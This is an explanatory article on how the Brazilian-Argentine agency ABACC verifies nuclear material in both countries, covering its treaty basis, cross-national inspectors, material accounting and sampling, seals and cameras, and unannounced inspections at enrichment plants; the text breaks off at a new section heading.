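# How ABACC inspects nuclear facilities in Brazil and Argentina

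## The agency and its cross-national inspectors

The Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), based in Rio de Janeiro, checks that neither Brazil nor Argentina diverts nuclear material to weapons. Since 1992 it has sent Brazilian inspectors to nuclear facilities in Argentina and Argentine inspectors to those in Brazil. ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* lists about 75 facilities, two thirds of them in Argentina, ranging from power reactors and uranium enrichment plants to small research laboratories. Dunlap notes in *ABACC to the future* (2022) that no other pair of countries runs such an agency.

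Specialists call these checks safeguards. They are meant to detect in time whether anyone is diverting nuclear material, which means taking declared material for a forbidden use. Inspectors do not guard the material and cannot stop a government from moving it.

To compare a tonne of reactor fuel with a few kilograms of plutonium, inspectors use a unit called the significant quantity. It is the approximate amount of material from which one could not rule out the making of a bomb, with an allowance for what the manufacturing process would waste. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material around the world, sets the values:

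| Material | One significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 percent uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Low-enriched uranium (under 20 percent) | 75 kg of uranium-235 |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes |
| Depleted uranium | 20 tonnes |

Reactor fuel enriched to 4 percent reaches one significant quantity at about 1.9 tonnes of uranium. At the end of 2024 the two countries together held 4,655 significant quantities. Plutonium in spent fuel counts the same toward this total as plutonium that a chemical plant has already separated, so the total is not the number of bombs the two countries could readily make.

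The two countries reached this arrangement over eleven years. In 1980 their military governments signed an accord on peaceful nuclear cooperation, which led to informal meetings of experts but, as Dunlap points out, contained no promise to renounce weapons. Elected presidents set up a joint working group of scientists and officials in 1985, and Sara Kutchesfahani (Nuclear Engineering International, 2012) credits that group with designing the mutual inspections. In 1987 a Brazilian delegation visited Argentina's enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, and in 1988 Argentine experts saw Brazil's centrifuge plant at Iperó. Enrichment plants can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so each side was showing the other some of its most sensitive work. On 28 November 1990 Presidents Fernando Collor and Carlos Menem approved the Common System of Accounting and Control (SCCC), a single set of rules for all nuclear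 material in both countries. The English text that Burns circulated in *Declaration on the Common Nuclear Policy of Brazil and Argentina* (1990) gave officials 45 days to exchange lists of facilities and inventories and to make the first inspections of each other's central registers. The Bilateral Agreement, the treaty that created ABACC, followed on 18 July 1991 and entered into force that December.

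In *Afternoon Session*, a talk given in Israel in about 1996, Marco Marzo recalled that the technicians who drafted the common system in 1990 expected the Brazilian and Argentine nuclear energy commissions to inspect each other's countries. Nobody had told them that there would be a joint agency or that the IAEA would have a role. Marzo was one of ABACC's two planning and evaluation officers when he gave the talk, and was its Secretary when it issued the 2024 report. Improvised mutual inspections began in early 1991, before the treaty existed. When the governments then decided to bring in the IAEA, the drafters had to rework the whole system to fit the IAEA's model for countries that place all their nuclear material under safeguards, and plant operators had to change how they kept records.

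The agency probably made the scheme easier to accept. Under the original plan, a disputed measurement would have immediately put the two national commissions in conflict. Under the current arrangement, the finding comes from ABACC, which both countries run.

### What the treaty requires, and what follows a breach

Under the Bilateral Agreement, each country undertakes to use nuclear material and facilities only for peaceful purposes. According to NTI, a US organisation that works on nuclear risks, each also undertakes not to test, make, acquire or store a nuclear weapon, or help anyone else to do so. ABACC's task is to verify this "with a reasonable degree of certainty", a phrase from the treaty's annex, which Böhlke reprints in Portuguese.

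Marzo stressed that the "peaceful" activities covered by the system include the armed forces' nuclear work, so inspectors have to enter an enrichment plant on a Brazilian navy base, which has a military hierarchy and holds secrets unrelated to the plant.

The inspection rules have a large exception for nuclear material used to propel vehicles, and the annex names submarines. While a country is using material this way, ABACC suspends its inspections of that material and its access to the records, but keeps a note of the total quantity and composition. The ordinary rules apply again once the material leaves that use. The exception matters in practice because Brazil is developing a nuclear-powered submarine.

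The treaty requires the Secretariat, ABACC's permanent staff, to tell the governing Commission at once about any discrepancy it finds in a country's records. The Commission then tells the country, which must correct the problem. If a country has failed to keep its commitments, the Commission informs both governments.

If one country seriously breaches the agreement, Article XIX allows the other to end it or suspend it, in whole or in part, and to notify the Secretaries-General of the United Nations and the Organization of American States. The treaty does not define a serious breach, and it leaves disagreements about its meaning to diplomats rather than a court or arbitrator. Either country can also leave without alleging a breach, by giving six months' notice. Any stronger response to a breach would have to come from outside the treaty, most likely through the IAEA, whose Board of Governors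 can report a violation to the UN Security Council.

### Four levels of control

Four parties share the work of accounting for and checking all declared nuclear material. The operator runs the plant, measures the material and keeps the accounts. The national authority licenses the plant, carries out domestic inspections and sends the accounts to ABACC. In 2024 this authority was the Autoridad Regulatoria Nuclear in Argentina and the Comissão Nacional de Energia Nuclear in Brazil. ABACC checks the accounts and inspects the plant, and the IAEA also inspects it.

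The founders at first wanted something closer to Euratom, the European Union's nuclear agency. Marzo explained that Euratom deals directly with operators, whereas Brazil and Argentina kept their national authorities as a layer in between. Marzo thought that so many interfaces made the system complicated, but that it worked. ABACC's manuals for each type of plant therefore have to set out the operator's obligations to the national authority and the authority's obligations to ABACC, which the IAEA's equivalent documents leave out.

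ABACC has two organs. The Commission, which sets policy and supervises the staff, has four members, two appointed by each country. By custom, each country appoints the head of its nuclear regulator or commission and someone from its foreign ministry, although the treaty sets no qualifications. The treaty gives neither side a casting vote and lets the Commission write its own rules of procedure.

The Secretariat does the daily work with twelve officers, six Argentines and six Brazilians. The two most senior officers, one from each country, alternate each year as Secretary and deputy. The treaty gave the first turn as Secretary to the country that does not host the headquarters, Argentina. Under them, planning and evaluation, operations, accounting and technical support each have one Argentine and one Brazilian officer.

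The IAEA's role comes from the Quadripartite Agreement, which Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA signed on 13 December 1991 and which took effect in March 1994. The Centre for International Law's *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991) requires the IAEA to verify the findings of the common system, including by making independent measurements and observations. The same article requires the IAEA to take "due account" of the common system's effectiveness, and the next requires both agencies to avoid unnecessary duplication.

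The duty to reach independent conclusions conflicts with the duty to avoid duplication, as Marzo said openly, because an inspectorate that wants its own conclusion has a reason to repeat the other's measurements. In the first years, the IAEA favoured independence. Five or six inspectors from the two agencies might crowd into a very small laboratory that held a few kilograms of material, perhaps only natural uranium. Marzo attributed this to the IAEA's 25 difficult years with Euratom, though that is one side's account of a dispute. The agencies later approved guidelines for coordination and now inspect jointly, often with shared equipment. They held 28 technical meetings in 2024, some with the national authorities.

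The Quadripartite Agreement also allows the IAEA to request only the minimum information it needs. If a country regards a plant's design as particularly sensitive, IAEA staff must read the design documents on that country's premises or at ABACC and leave them there. The two countries may object, through ABACC, to individual IAEA inspectors. If they object so often that inspections suffer, the matter goes to the IAEA's Board.

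### Who inspects whom

The governments of Brazil and Argentina propose candidates for ABACC inspector, and the Commission checks their qualifications and approves a list. The Secretariat then picks inspectors from the list for one mission at a time and gives them their instructions. The inspections are cross-national because Article XIII of the treaty requires the Secretariat to send nationals of one country to the facilities of the other. Each country holds two of the Commission's four seats, so it takes part in approving the people who will inspect its own plants.

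When a mission ends, the inspectors return to their regular jobs. ABACC describes them as employees of the two countries' nuclear industries, and none works for the agency full time. Around 1996, the list had about 70 inspectors, roughly 35 from each country. By 2024 it had grown to 100, and that year the Secretariat called up 27 of the 53 Brazilians and 28 of the 47 Argentines.

Work at Brazilian plants took 387 inspector-days in 2024 (an inspector-day is one inspector at a facility for one day), and work at Argentine plants took 156. Argentine inspectors, who inspect the Brazilian plants, therefore averaged around two weeks each in the field, and Brazilian inspectors less than one week. Much of the difference came from the transfer of spent fuel into dry storage at Brazil's Angra 2 power station between April and September, which needed an inspector on site almost continuously. For every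 day inspectors spent in a plant, they worked about two and a quarter days for ABACC in total, and the rest of that time went largely on preparing inspections and writing reports.

Part-time staff gave the agency expertise that it could not have afforded to keep on its payroll. Marzo said that in its early years ABACC tried to pair a safeguards expert with someone who designed or operated the type of plant being inspected. At a fuel fabrication plant, the safeguards expert would concentrate on the books and the measurements, while the fuel specialist walked through the building looking for changes that the operator had not declared. In 2014 Sonia Fernández Moreno, then one of ABACC's planning and evaluation directors, told Dunlap that the agency still called on engineers as well as safeguards specialists. In Dunlap's account of that interview, ABACC's teams know the plants they visit in technical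 detail, while IAEA inspectors may not. ABACC's own officers are not neutral on that comparison, but the reasoning behind it is sound, because a person who has run a process knows where material tends to collect and which explanations for a loss make no sense.

Part-time inspectors need regular training. A reactor engineer does not start out knowing how to audit a material ledger or maintain a chain of seals, and someone who inspects for a week or two a year forgets what they learned. ABACC trained 51 participants in four courses and two workshops in 2024.

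### Collusion and trade secrets

One concern about this arrangement is that inspectors from one country's nuclear industry might go easy on the other's, knowing that its inspectors will soon be checking their own facilities. Another is that they might look too closely and take home what they learn about a competitor's centrifuges.

The treaty forbids everyone involved to reveal industrial, commercial or other confidential information, even after they leave ABACC. Enforcement is weaker than this wording suggests, because each country punishes its own nationals under its own law, wherever they committed the offence. If an Argentine inspector passed a Brazilian design to an Argentine laboratory, Brazil would have to rely on Argentina to prosecute an offence that had helped Argentina. Sending plant specialists makes the problem worse, because the inspectors best able to spot a concealed change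 are also the best able to understand a new machine. ABACC took some care over this by pairing an Argentine inspector with an Argentine officer from the Secretariat for the early unannounced inspections of Brazil's enrichment plant.

The usual answer to the charge of collusion is that inspectors have a national interest in catching violations by the other country. Marzo said that inspectors are proud to represent their country and know that a nuclear weapon in the neighbouring country would be very bad for it. This argument is persuasive when only one country cheats, because an Argentine inspector who overlooked missing Brazilian plutonium would be helping a foreign plant manager and putting Argentina at risk. It is much less persuasive for small irregularities that both countries' nuclear industries would rather forget, and national interest gives no protection if both governments want to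 ignore violations.

The two industries have also grown closer than rivals usually are. The 1990 declaration already referred to industrial integration, joint projects and exchanges of nuclear material. Marzo argued that this closeness makes a secret programme likely to leak, because the few people who know how to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel are always in contact and almost all of them take part in ABACC's work. That may well be right, but a small circle of colleagues inspecting one another is also what sceptics object to.

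Legal rules also keep the inspected country from pressuring visiting inspectors. While on a mission, inspectors answer only to the Secretariat, and an August 1991 protocol gives them privileges and immunities. Brazil's 1992 agreement with ABACC, printed in the Diário Oficial's *Decreto No 1.090, de 21 de março de 1994* (1994), protects the agency's premises, archives and correspondence from search. The rules protect inspectors less against pressure from their own country, where they have careers to return to. The Secretariat's Brazilian officers have little formal protection in Brazil, since the 1992 agreement grants them only one of the privileges that their Argentine colleagues receive there.

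Marzo said that ABACC's officers earned about twice the average for similar posts in their countries, partly to support their independence, and that inspectors received a very good daily allowance. Asked whether governments pressed the agency towards particular conclusions, he replied that no one had ever done so in his case. In ABACC's *Messages from the Secretaries*, the agency's two heads also list independence among the reasons for its reputation. These accounts come from people with a stake in the agency's reputation, and the two governments, through the Commission, appoint the officers, issue their guidelines and approve their budget.

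The remaining protection is the IAEA, which belongs to neither country's nuclear industry and takes its own measurements at the same plants. It is the only one of these protections that would still work if the two governments both wanted ABACC to see nothing. But its value depends on the IAEA continuing to do enough of the work itself, and it weakens slightly each time the two agencies share work to save effort.

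### Staff and money

ABACC is small. In 2024 it had eleven administrative and auxiliary staff besides the twelve officers. Its budget in about 1996 was $3.5 million, which Marzo called a lot of money for the two countries. It covered the inspectors' travel and daily allowances but not their salaries, which their own countries paid.

Under the treaty, the two governments are to fund the agency equitably, and Dunlap reports that they split the total of about $5 million a year equally. US consumer prices rose by more than 80 percent between 1996 and 2022, so the $5 million bought less than the smaller 1996 budget had, even though the list of inspectors had grown. The 2024 annual report contains no budget. If spending was still near $5 million that year, it came to roughly $9,000 for each day an inspector spent in a plant, including the cameras, the Rio office and all other expenses.

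The full cost is higher because other organizations bear much of it. Employers keep paying the engineers they release to ABACC. ABACC has no laboratories, so it sends its samples to national ones. Marzo's former safeguards division at the Brazilian commission grew from six people to twelve or more once the agreements took effect, and Argentina's grew similarly. In the early years, the US Department of Energy helped train inspectors and gave $400,000 for surveillance equipment, where Marzo admitted that ABACC lacked funds and experience.

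## How nuclear material is counted and the count is checked

Nuclear accounting resembles a shop's stocktaking, except that much of the stock is powder, liquid or gas, which nobody can measure exactly. The basic unit is the material balance area, a plant or part of one for which the operator records all the nuclear material that enters, leaves and remains. The operator weighs and analyses the material at fixed points, mainly entrances, exits and stores. Under IAEA rules, a country can request a separate area around a process step that involves trade secrets, so that inspectors can check what goes in and comes out while seeing less of the process.

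The operator keeps a ledger for each area, backed by shipping papers, weighing records and laboratory results. According to NTI, ABACC receives three kinds of report through the national authority. An inventory change report lists every movement of material over a period such as a month. A physical inventory listing, usually made once a year, shows what the operator found on a particular date. A material balance report combines the movements and the inventory for the whole period and gives the difference between them.

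### The gap between the books and the measurements

That difference is the material unaccounted for:

Material unaccounted for = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − measured closing inventory

The first three terms give the book inventory, the amount that should be in the plant if every entry is right. Take an invented fuel plant that handles uranium enriched to 4 percent:

| Invented example | Uranium |
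|---|---|
| Opening inventory | 10,000 kg |
| Receipts | + 5,000 kg |
| Shipments | − 4,900 kg |
| Book inventory | 10,100 kg |
| Measured closing inventory | 10,085 kg |
| Material unaccounted for | 15 kg |

The missing 15 kg is less than one percent of a significant quantity, which for this uranium is 1,875 kg (containing 75 kg of uranium-235).

If the measurement error for the whole balance is 20 kg (one standard deviation) and errors follow a normal distribution, a plant that had lost nothing would still show an apparent loss or gain of 15 kg or more about 45 percent of the time. An error of 20 kg is realistic, because the IAEA's safeguards glossary gives an expected error of 0.3 percent for uranium fuel fabrication, which is 15 kg on 5,000 kg and 30 kg on 10,000 kg. Powder settling in ducts and filters and clerical mistakes also cause gaps, so a fuel plant that reported a gap of exactly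 zero every year would look more suspicious than this one.

At reactors, the gap between the recorded and counted amounts should be zero, because the fuel comes in numbered assemblies that inspectors can count. Any other figure needs an explanation.

A small gap does not rule out theft either. Someone could have taken exactly 15 kg, or 40 kg while measurement errors hid 25 kg of the loss. A thief who relies on this would not alter the records and would hope that the loss passes for measurement error. At the invented plant, even someone who took 60 kg a year, three times the standard error, would need 31 years to collect a significant quantity. Inspectors also add up the gaps from year to year, and losses from steady theft accumulate while random errors partly cancel out. Errors from a scale that always reads low would not cancel out, which is one reason inspectors also check the operator's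 instruments.

Material accounting gives weaker protection as plants get bigger. With an error of 0.3 percent, a plant handling 625 tonnes of this uranium would have a standard error of one significant quantity. For plutonium reprocessing, the expected error is 1 percent and a significant quantity is 8 kg, so a plant handling 800 kg of plutonium would reach the same point. Marzo described the Brazilian and Argentine plants of the 1990s as very small, which made accounting a better check there than it would be in a country with a large reprocessing industry.

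An operator could also hide the removal of material by falsifying the inventory. If the operator of the invented plant removed 1,875 kg and kept listing the empty drums as full, the formula would still give a gap of 15 kg. To catch this, someone other than the operator has to measure the drums.

Inspectors do not need to measure all of them. The IAEA's basic formula for the number of items to check is:

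n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of items, β is the acceptable chance of missing the diversion, and D is the smallest number of items a thief would have to empty to get the target amount. If the hypothetical plant keeps its uranium in 400 drums of about 25 kg each, a thief would have to empty 75 of them to get a significant quantity. Inspectors need to open only 13 drums, picked at random, to have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one empty.

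A thief could instead take a little from every drum, in this case just under 5 kg. Every drum would then hold less than recorded, but a quick test might not detect the difference. Inspectors therefore make rough checks on many items and accurate measurements on a few.

Operators can also falsify the books by overstating the uranium in their waste, which lowers the book inventory and can hide a theft. The calculation also assumes that inspectors know every way in and out of the plant, so they compare the buildings with the declared designs. ABACC made 61 visits for this purpose in 2024.

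### A routine inspection

ABACC divides an inspection into three stages. In the first, inspectors come to the agency for a briefing on the plant and collect their instruments and metal seals.

In the second, inspectors go to the plant, where the operator's staff accompany them throughout. They audit the ledger against its supporting documents and then the plant's operating records. At a reactor, for example, inspectors can use the record of power output to estimate how much plutonium the fuel should contain. They also compare the ledger with the reports the country has already submitted. The audit gives them an up-to-date book inventory to compare with the material itself.

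Inspectors then count containers, check identification numbers and measure a selection. They take most measurements without opening the container. Uranium and plutonium emit gamma rays at characteristic energies, so a detector can identify the isotopes inside and help estimate their amounts. Other instruments count neutrons. When inspectors need greater accuracy, they send a small sample to a laboratory, where the analysis usually destroys it. They also check the seals and cameras that earlier teams left.

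In the third stage, the inspectors return to ABACC, write their report and enter their data in the inspection database. They hand back the equipment, any unused seals and any seals they removed from the plant.

Evaluation has two steps. Marzo explained that ABACC asks inspectors to make the first assessment at the plant because it does not want "robot inspectors" who only fill out forms. An inspector who notices something odd while still on site can question the operator or measure a drum again. Officers at headquarters then check the inventory, the material balance, and any differences between what one plant shipped and another received. If a supplier declares 100 kg in a drum and the customer measures 95 kg, someone has to explain the 5 kg difference. ABACC sends its assessment to the country's national authority.

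### Seals and cameras

Seals save inspectors a lot of time by letting them rely on an earlier measurement instead of remeasuring every container on every visit. An inspector loops a wire through the lid or door and closes the loop with a seal that nobody can open without leaving evidence.

A seal is only useful if nobody can replace it with a copy. In the 1990s, ABACC staff at headquarters in Rio put a unique mark in each metal seal and photographed it before an inspector took the seal to a plant. When an inspector later removed the seal, staff in Rio cut it open and compared the mark with the photograph. This method is reliable but slow, because each seal has to go back to headquarters to be checked. Electronic seals record each opening and closing, and inspectors can read them at the plant, which avoids the delay. ABACC applied about 2,000 metal seals in its first four years. By comparison,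 the IAEA, which inspects far more countries, verified 27,900 seals in 2021.

Inspectors have to examine the container and the wire as well as the seal, because someone could take off the back of a cabinet and leave the seal on the front intact. A broken seal does not prove a theft, since workers can break seals by accident or in an emergency. The remedy is to measure the contents again.

Cameras cover the periods between inspections. In the mid-1990s ABACC was installing its first surveillance system, at Brazil's enrichment plant. In 2024 there were 80 safeguards cameras in the two countries, 47 of them owned by ABACC, and the agency finished modernising the surveillance systems at some of the main plants. At four power reactors (Atucha I, Atucha II and Embalse in Argentina and Angra 2 in Brazil), equipment sends data about its own condition to headquarters, so technicians can repair some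 faults before inspectors lose track of the material. ABACC also held a course for 12 Brazilian inspectors that covered two newer tools, a package for reviewing surveillance data and a laser curtain (ABACC, 2025).

### Samples and laboratories

ABACC relies on national laboratories to analyse its samples. In the 1990s it sent each country's samples to laboratories in the other, so that neither country would be checking itself. Marzo called the arrangement complicated and expensive, because moving nuclear samples around South America was very difficult. At a later IAEA symposium, Bezerra, Araujo and Pereira confirmed in *Experience of Brazilian Safeguards Analytical Laboratory in DA Analysis* that the Brazilian nuclear commission's laboratory was analysing samples from ABACC's inspections in Argentina.

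It is unclear whether every sample still crosses the border. ABACC's annual report for 2024 states that the agency's network of laboratories does the analysis, but not which country's laboratories handle which samples. ABACC's *Partners Laboratories* lists three laboratories at Argentina's atomic energy commission and two in Brazil. One of the Brazilian laboratories belongs to the navy's technology centre in São Paulo, and a navy base houses an enrichment plant that ABACC inspects. If samples from that plant now stay in Brazil, ABACC has lost much of the protection that exchanging samples gave it.

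The laboratories test one another's competence through inter-comparison exercises, in which several laboratories analyse test samples and compare their results. ABACC (2017) describes a meeting where representatives of both countries' laboratories discussed one such exercise. The network was still taking part in exercises run by the IAEA in 2024. These exercises are a good way to find a badly calibrated instrument, but they are unlikely to expose a laboratory that measures test samples honestly and alters one result from a real inspection.

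Samples from enrichment plants are hard to transport because the plants process uranium as uranium hexafluoride, a corrosive compound. Inspectors traditionally collected it as a gas in small sealed containers. ABACC developed an alternative with the Argentine chemist Osvaldo Cristallini and laboratories in both countries. In the ABACC-Cristallini method, the gas passes over pellets of alumina (aluminium oxide), which hold the uranium on their surface. According to ABACC's *Development of the Method*, the pellets are easy to transport and keep the uranium's original isotopic composition, so inspectors can still check its enrichment. The method also uses less nuclear material and produces less waste than the old technique, and its results are as accurate.

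Laboratories in Argentina, Brazil, Germany, Belgium and France and at the IAEA validated the method, and the standards body ASTM International certified it. ABACC first used it in a routine inspection in 2024, at least seven years after the laboratories began discussing certification. That year the IAEA was still considering whether to approve the method for its own routine use. Until the IAEA approves it, the method cannot fully replace the old one in the two agencies' joint inspections.

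ABACC also takes environmental samples, usually by wiping surfaces with a clean cloth. Analysts examine uranium particles from the cloth, and a particle enriched beyond the declared level would be evidence of unreported activity. Brazil and Argentina had to develop this skill, and *The Development of Low-Level Measurement Capabilities for Total and Isotopic Uranium* (2005) describes a programme that ABACC began in June 1998 with the US Department of Energy, in which two American national laboratories trained Brazilian and Argentine staff.

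### From duplicate equipment to joint use

The IAEA's early preference for independence led to duplicate equipment as well as crowded laboratories. Each agency put its own seal on the same container. IAEA inspectors brought their own gamma-ray analysers from Vienna. Marzo said they used ABACC's only when their own broke down. He thought the IAEA should use ABACC's analysers and calibrate them with its own reference standards, so that the measurement would not depend on trusting ABACC.

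The coordination guidelines followed in 1997. Marzo had called an early draft "water with sugar" because it did little more than let both agencies use seals that each could read. The agencies have since gone further and now share seals, cameras, detectors and measuring instruments, an arrangement they call joint use.

*The New Software For Joint Auditing Of Records ABACC-IAEA* (Dunley and Llacer, 2021) describes the software that inspectors from both agencies use to audit a plant's records together. ABACC developed the first version in 2001, and the agencies began using it officially in September 2004. ABACC started work on a replacement in 2018. The IAEA tested it and asked for changes to the reports it would receive, and the two agencies agreed on which inspectors could access what. They have used the new version in all their accounting audits since February 2020.

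Sharing instruments saves money and spares the operator a second round of questions, but it makes faults and tampering harder to detect. When each agency had its own instrument, a problem had to affect both instruments to go unnoticed. Now one compromised camera could mislead both agencies, and more than half of the cameras belong to ABACC, which Brazil and Argentina run.

To limit this risk, according to an IAEA presentation on joint use, the agency requires the head of its safeguards department to approve each arrangement, and requires a study of how someone could tamper with the system in the way the partners will use it. The equipment must also let the IAEA confirm that data are genuine and come from the right device. These rules make tampering harder but cannot fully replace a second measurement on separate equipment. The IAEA's independence therefore depends more than it used to on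 how well it tests the shared equipment and on whether it analyses the data itself.

### The workload, and the burden on one plant

ABACC's figures for 2024 give an idea of how much checking this involves:

| Activity in 2024 | Number |
|---|---|
| Accounting reports processed | 579 |
| Accounting audits at plants | 95 |
| Non-destructive measurements | 1,581 |
| Nuclear material samples | 49 |
| Environmental samples | 56 |
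| Seals applied | 1,265 |
| ABACC cameras in use | 47 |

ABACC carried out 112 inspections that year, so inspectors averaged about 14 non-destructive measurements per inspection and fewer than one material sample for every two inspections. Laboratory analysis is the most accurate check, but the agency uses it sparingly. The numbers for 2025 were similar, with ABACC reporting 119 inspections, 45 samples and 45 cameras.

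How often inspectors come and how long they stay matters to a plant's operator. *Regional Safeguards Arrangements*, by Marzo, Lee Gonzales and colleagues, gives figures from the 1990s for CONUAR, a fuel fabrication plant in Argentina. ABACC normally made one full inventory check and three interim inspections there each year. Together these took 21 inspector-days, or ten to eleven days in the plant for a team of two. Those 21 inspector-days were about 3 percent of ABACC's inspection effort in 1996. CONUAR also had to take its own inventory, keep the records and provide staff to accompany the inspectors, and the IAEA had its own work to do at the plant.

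ABACC's rules set the number of inspections according to the amount and type of material, the plant's strategic importance, its links with other plants and the quality of the operator's measurements. CONUAR's schedule also makes sense given the IAEA's estimate that a country with all the necessary plants ready would need 3 to 12 months to turn natural or low-enriched uranium into finished metal parts for a weapon. With one inspection a year, a country could divert uranium just after the inspectors left and finish the parts before they returned. Four evenly spaced inspections would reduce the interval to about three months, the short end of the IAEA's estimate.

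## Unannounced and short-notice inspections

ABACC and the IAEA also carry out inspections on dates the operator does not know, because four evenly spaced visits a year are not enough for a plant that could make bomb material between visits. That schedule may be enough for a fuel fabrication plant such as CONUAR.

| Inspection | What prompts it | Warning to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | The yearly plan | The operator knows the date in advance |
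| Short-notice random | A randomly chosen date | Shortly before the inspection starts |
| Unannounced | A date that the inspectorate keeps secret | None until the inspectors arrive |
| Special or challenge | A particular suspicion | Usually some, because the parties consult or negotiate first |

Inspectors carry out some unannounced inspections every year whether or not they suspect anything, so an inspection does not imply an accusation and is easier for a country to accept. Inspections prompted by suspicion are more awkward. The IAEA's standard agreements allow it to ask for a special inspection when a country's information is inadequate. Marzo could not name an article that would let ABACC follow up a press report with such an inspection, though he was sure that a country would grant access if ABACC had a good reason.

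### Why enrichment plants need surprise

A centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas so that the heavier uranium-238 moves towards the wall, leaving the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. Each machine enriches the gas only slightly, so operators connect many of them in a cascade. The final enrichment depends on how the pipes link the machines and how often the gas passes through them. The same centrifuges can therefore produce uranium for reactor fuel or for weapons, and enriching uranium to 4 percent takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

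Material accounting can miss the misuse of an enrichment plant. Suppose an operator brings in undeclared uranium after the inspectors leave, enriches it to weapons grade, takes it away and returns the plant to normal. The books would still balance because neither the feed nor the product was ever recorded. The IAEA estimates that a country with everything ready could turn highly enriched uranium from a chemical compound into metal weapon parts in one to three weeks. An inspection two months later might find evidence of what had happened, but too late to do much about it.

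### Inspecting an enrichment plant on a navy base

ABACC began unannounced inspections of LEI, Brazil's enrichment plant at Iperó, in early 1995. Marzo described them in his talk in Israel, which the Institute for Science and International Security's *Argentina and Brazil* (1996) dates to 16 May 1996.

Marzo's Argentine counterpart as planning officer, Mr Biaggio, would tell him to expect an inspection of the plant sometime in the next four weeks. Biaggio then made the arrangements alone, and Marzo heard nothing more until the inspection was over.

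The Argentine inspectors spent a day travelling to Rio and half a day preparing. They then flew to São Paulo and drove for about an hour to the plant. They did not need to apply for visas, which would have given the Brazilian government notice. At the plant they showed their passports, and the operator checked their names against a list of people authorised to make such inspections. The operator could keep them waiting for two hours at most, and this was all the warning it had. An inspector from Brazil's national authority took part if he arrived in time, but the work went ahead either way. The whole process took ABACC about three days.

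Marzo's advance knowledge of unannounced inspections was a weakness. With three a year, if a Brazilian officer had passed on each four-week warning, the plant would have known that ABACC would not make a surprise visit in the other 40 weeks. Castro, Peixoto and Vicens (2006), in *ABACC's Experience on Implementing Unannounced Inspection Regimens*, describe a stricter rule, under which only the coordinator and the inspectors on the mission know about an inspection beforehand. ABACC and the IAEA can also each start an inspection without the other, so a leak from ABACC would not reveal every visit.

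Brazilian border officials could still notice Argentine inspectors entering the country at least half a day before they reached the plant. Their arrival gives limited warning of an unannounced inspection, because Argentine inspectors regularly enter Brazil for ordinary work and ABACC can add an unannounced inspection to a trip to another plant.

The military setting causes further difficulties, because guards at a navy base have good reason to stop foreigners who arrive without an appointment. ABACC, the IAEA and Brazil therefore agree in advance whom the inspectors should contact and how they will get in at any hour. The agencies keep the measuring instruments at the plant under seal, with spares, which also means inspectors don't have to bring most of their equipment onto the base. *Non-Proliferation and Safeguards* (Peixoto, 2010) lists a gamma-ray scanner, a neutron detector and a surveillance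 system among the equipment at the navy's site.

Once inside, inspectors make many of the same checks as on a routine visit. These include taking gas samples from process lines and cylinders, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Inspection innovation*. In 2004 the two agencies finished testing a "go/no-go" system for the cascade area, in which software interprets neutron measurements. A pass-or-fail result has the advantage of probably revealing less about the machines than detailed readings would.

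### What an operator could hide in two hours

Staff could disconnect a cylinder and wheel it away in two hours. A standard cylinder for highly enriched uranium holds about 25 kg of uranium hexafluoride, and two filled at 90 percent enrichment would contain more than a significant quantity. Staff could probably also pump the gas out of a cascade, which holds little gas at any moment. Rearranging the pipes would be much harder, and cleaning up well enough to defeat environmental sampling would be harder still.

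Cameras are the main protection against someone removing a cylinder. At plants where the agencies set up a temporary perimeter, cameras record the period between the inspectors' arrival at the gate and their entry to the cascade hall. Castro and colleagues describe the effect as freezing the situation when the inspectors arrive. Because an inspection may be inconclusive if a camera fails, they wanted the equipment to transmit reports on its own condition, so that the agencies would know before setting out whether an inspection could succeed. ABACC now has such a system at some power reactors, but its 2024 list of sites included no enrichment plant.

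The two-hour limit still applied in 2006, and in some cases the maximum delay during normal hours was one hour. ABACC's annual report for 2024 does not give a limit, so the rule may have changed.

### How often inspectors arrive unannounced

In the 1990s ABACC carried out nine inspections a year at LEI: one full inventory check, five interim inspections and three unannounced ones. Marzo and colleagues put the total at about 30 inspector-days, compared with 21 at CONUAR. LEI was a small plant, but they said it was complex to inspect, mainly because inspectors had to verify that it was operating as declared.

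A simple calculation shows how much protection a few surprise visits give. If inspectors choose *n* dates a year independently and at random, the chance that at least one falls during a period of misuse is:

P = 1 − (1 − t)^n

Here *t* is the length of the misuse as a fraction of the year.

| Length of misuse | 3 visits a year | 5 visits a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 23% | 35% |
| 2 months | 42% | 60% |
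| 4 months | 70% | 87% |

These figures assume that inspectors who arrive during the misuse will recognise it. They leave out scheduled inspections, cameras and any particles left behind, all of which make detection more likely. Even so, three visits a year would probably miss a short campaign. If the agencies tended to space out surprise visits, an operator could further reduce the risk of being caught by waiting until just after one. The dates therefore have to be random, which sometimes means returning within days.

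ABACC made four unannounced inspections in 2004, three at LEI and one at a demonstration plant on the same navy site, according to its *Annual Report 2004* (2004). The IAEA took part in all four and made another without ABACC. In 2024 ABACC made 17 unannounced inspections, 15 percent of its inspections that year. Marzo (2025), in *Future Challenges of Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Safeguards*, counted more than 350 unannounced inspections among the more than 3,500 ABACC had made since it began, or about a tenth.

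Fifteen of the 17 inspections in 2024 were in Brazil and two were in Argentina. Brazil has three enrichment plants and Argentina has two, so the number of plants cannot explain the gap. As of 1996, ABACC had never made an unannounced inspection in Argentina, because the enrichment plant there had closed for reconstruction. In 2006, Brazil's enrichment plants were permanently subject to unannounced inspections, while Argentina had only a temporary arrangement, for unusual work at reactors that refuel while running. If that difference still held in 2024, it probably explains most of the gap. If all 15 Brazilian inspections were at enrichment plants, the plants averaged five each.

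At the Argentine reactors, workers use heavy, shielded containers to move radioactive cobalt or replace instruments, but the same containers could carry spent fuel, and the cameras do not cover all the underwater work. During this work, either agency can send inspectors at any time to watch the pool and check the containers and their movement records. Inspectors give the national inspector at the site an hour's notice to speed up the radiation safety procedures, so the visits are not completely unannounced. Inspectors must also have been scanned beforehand for radioactivity in their bodies, and the national authority has a procedure to keep this requirement from interfering with surprise visits.

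### Short notice at conversion and fuel plants

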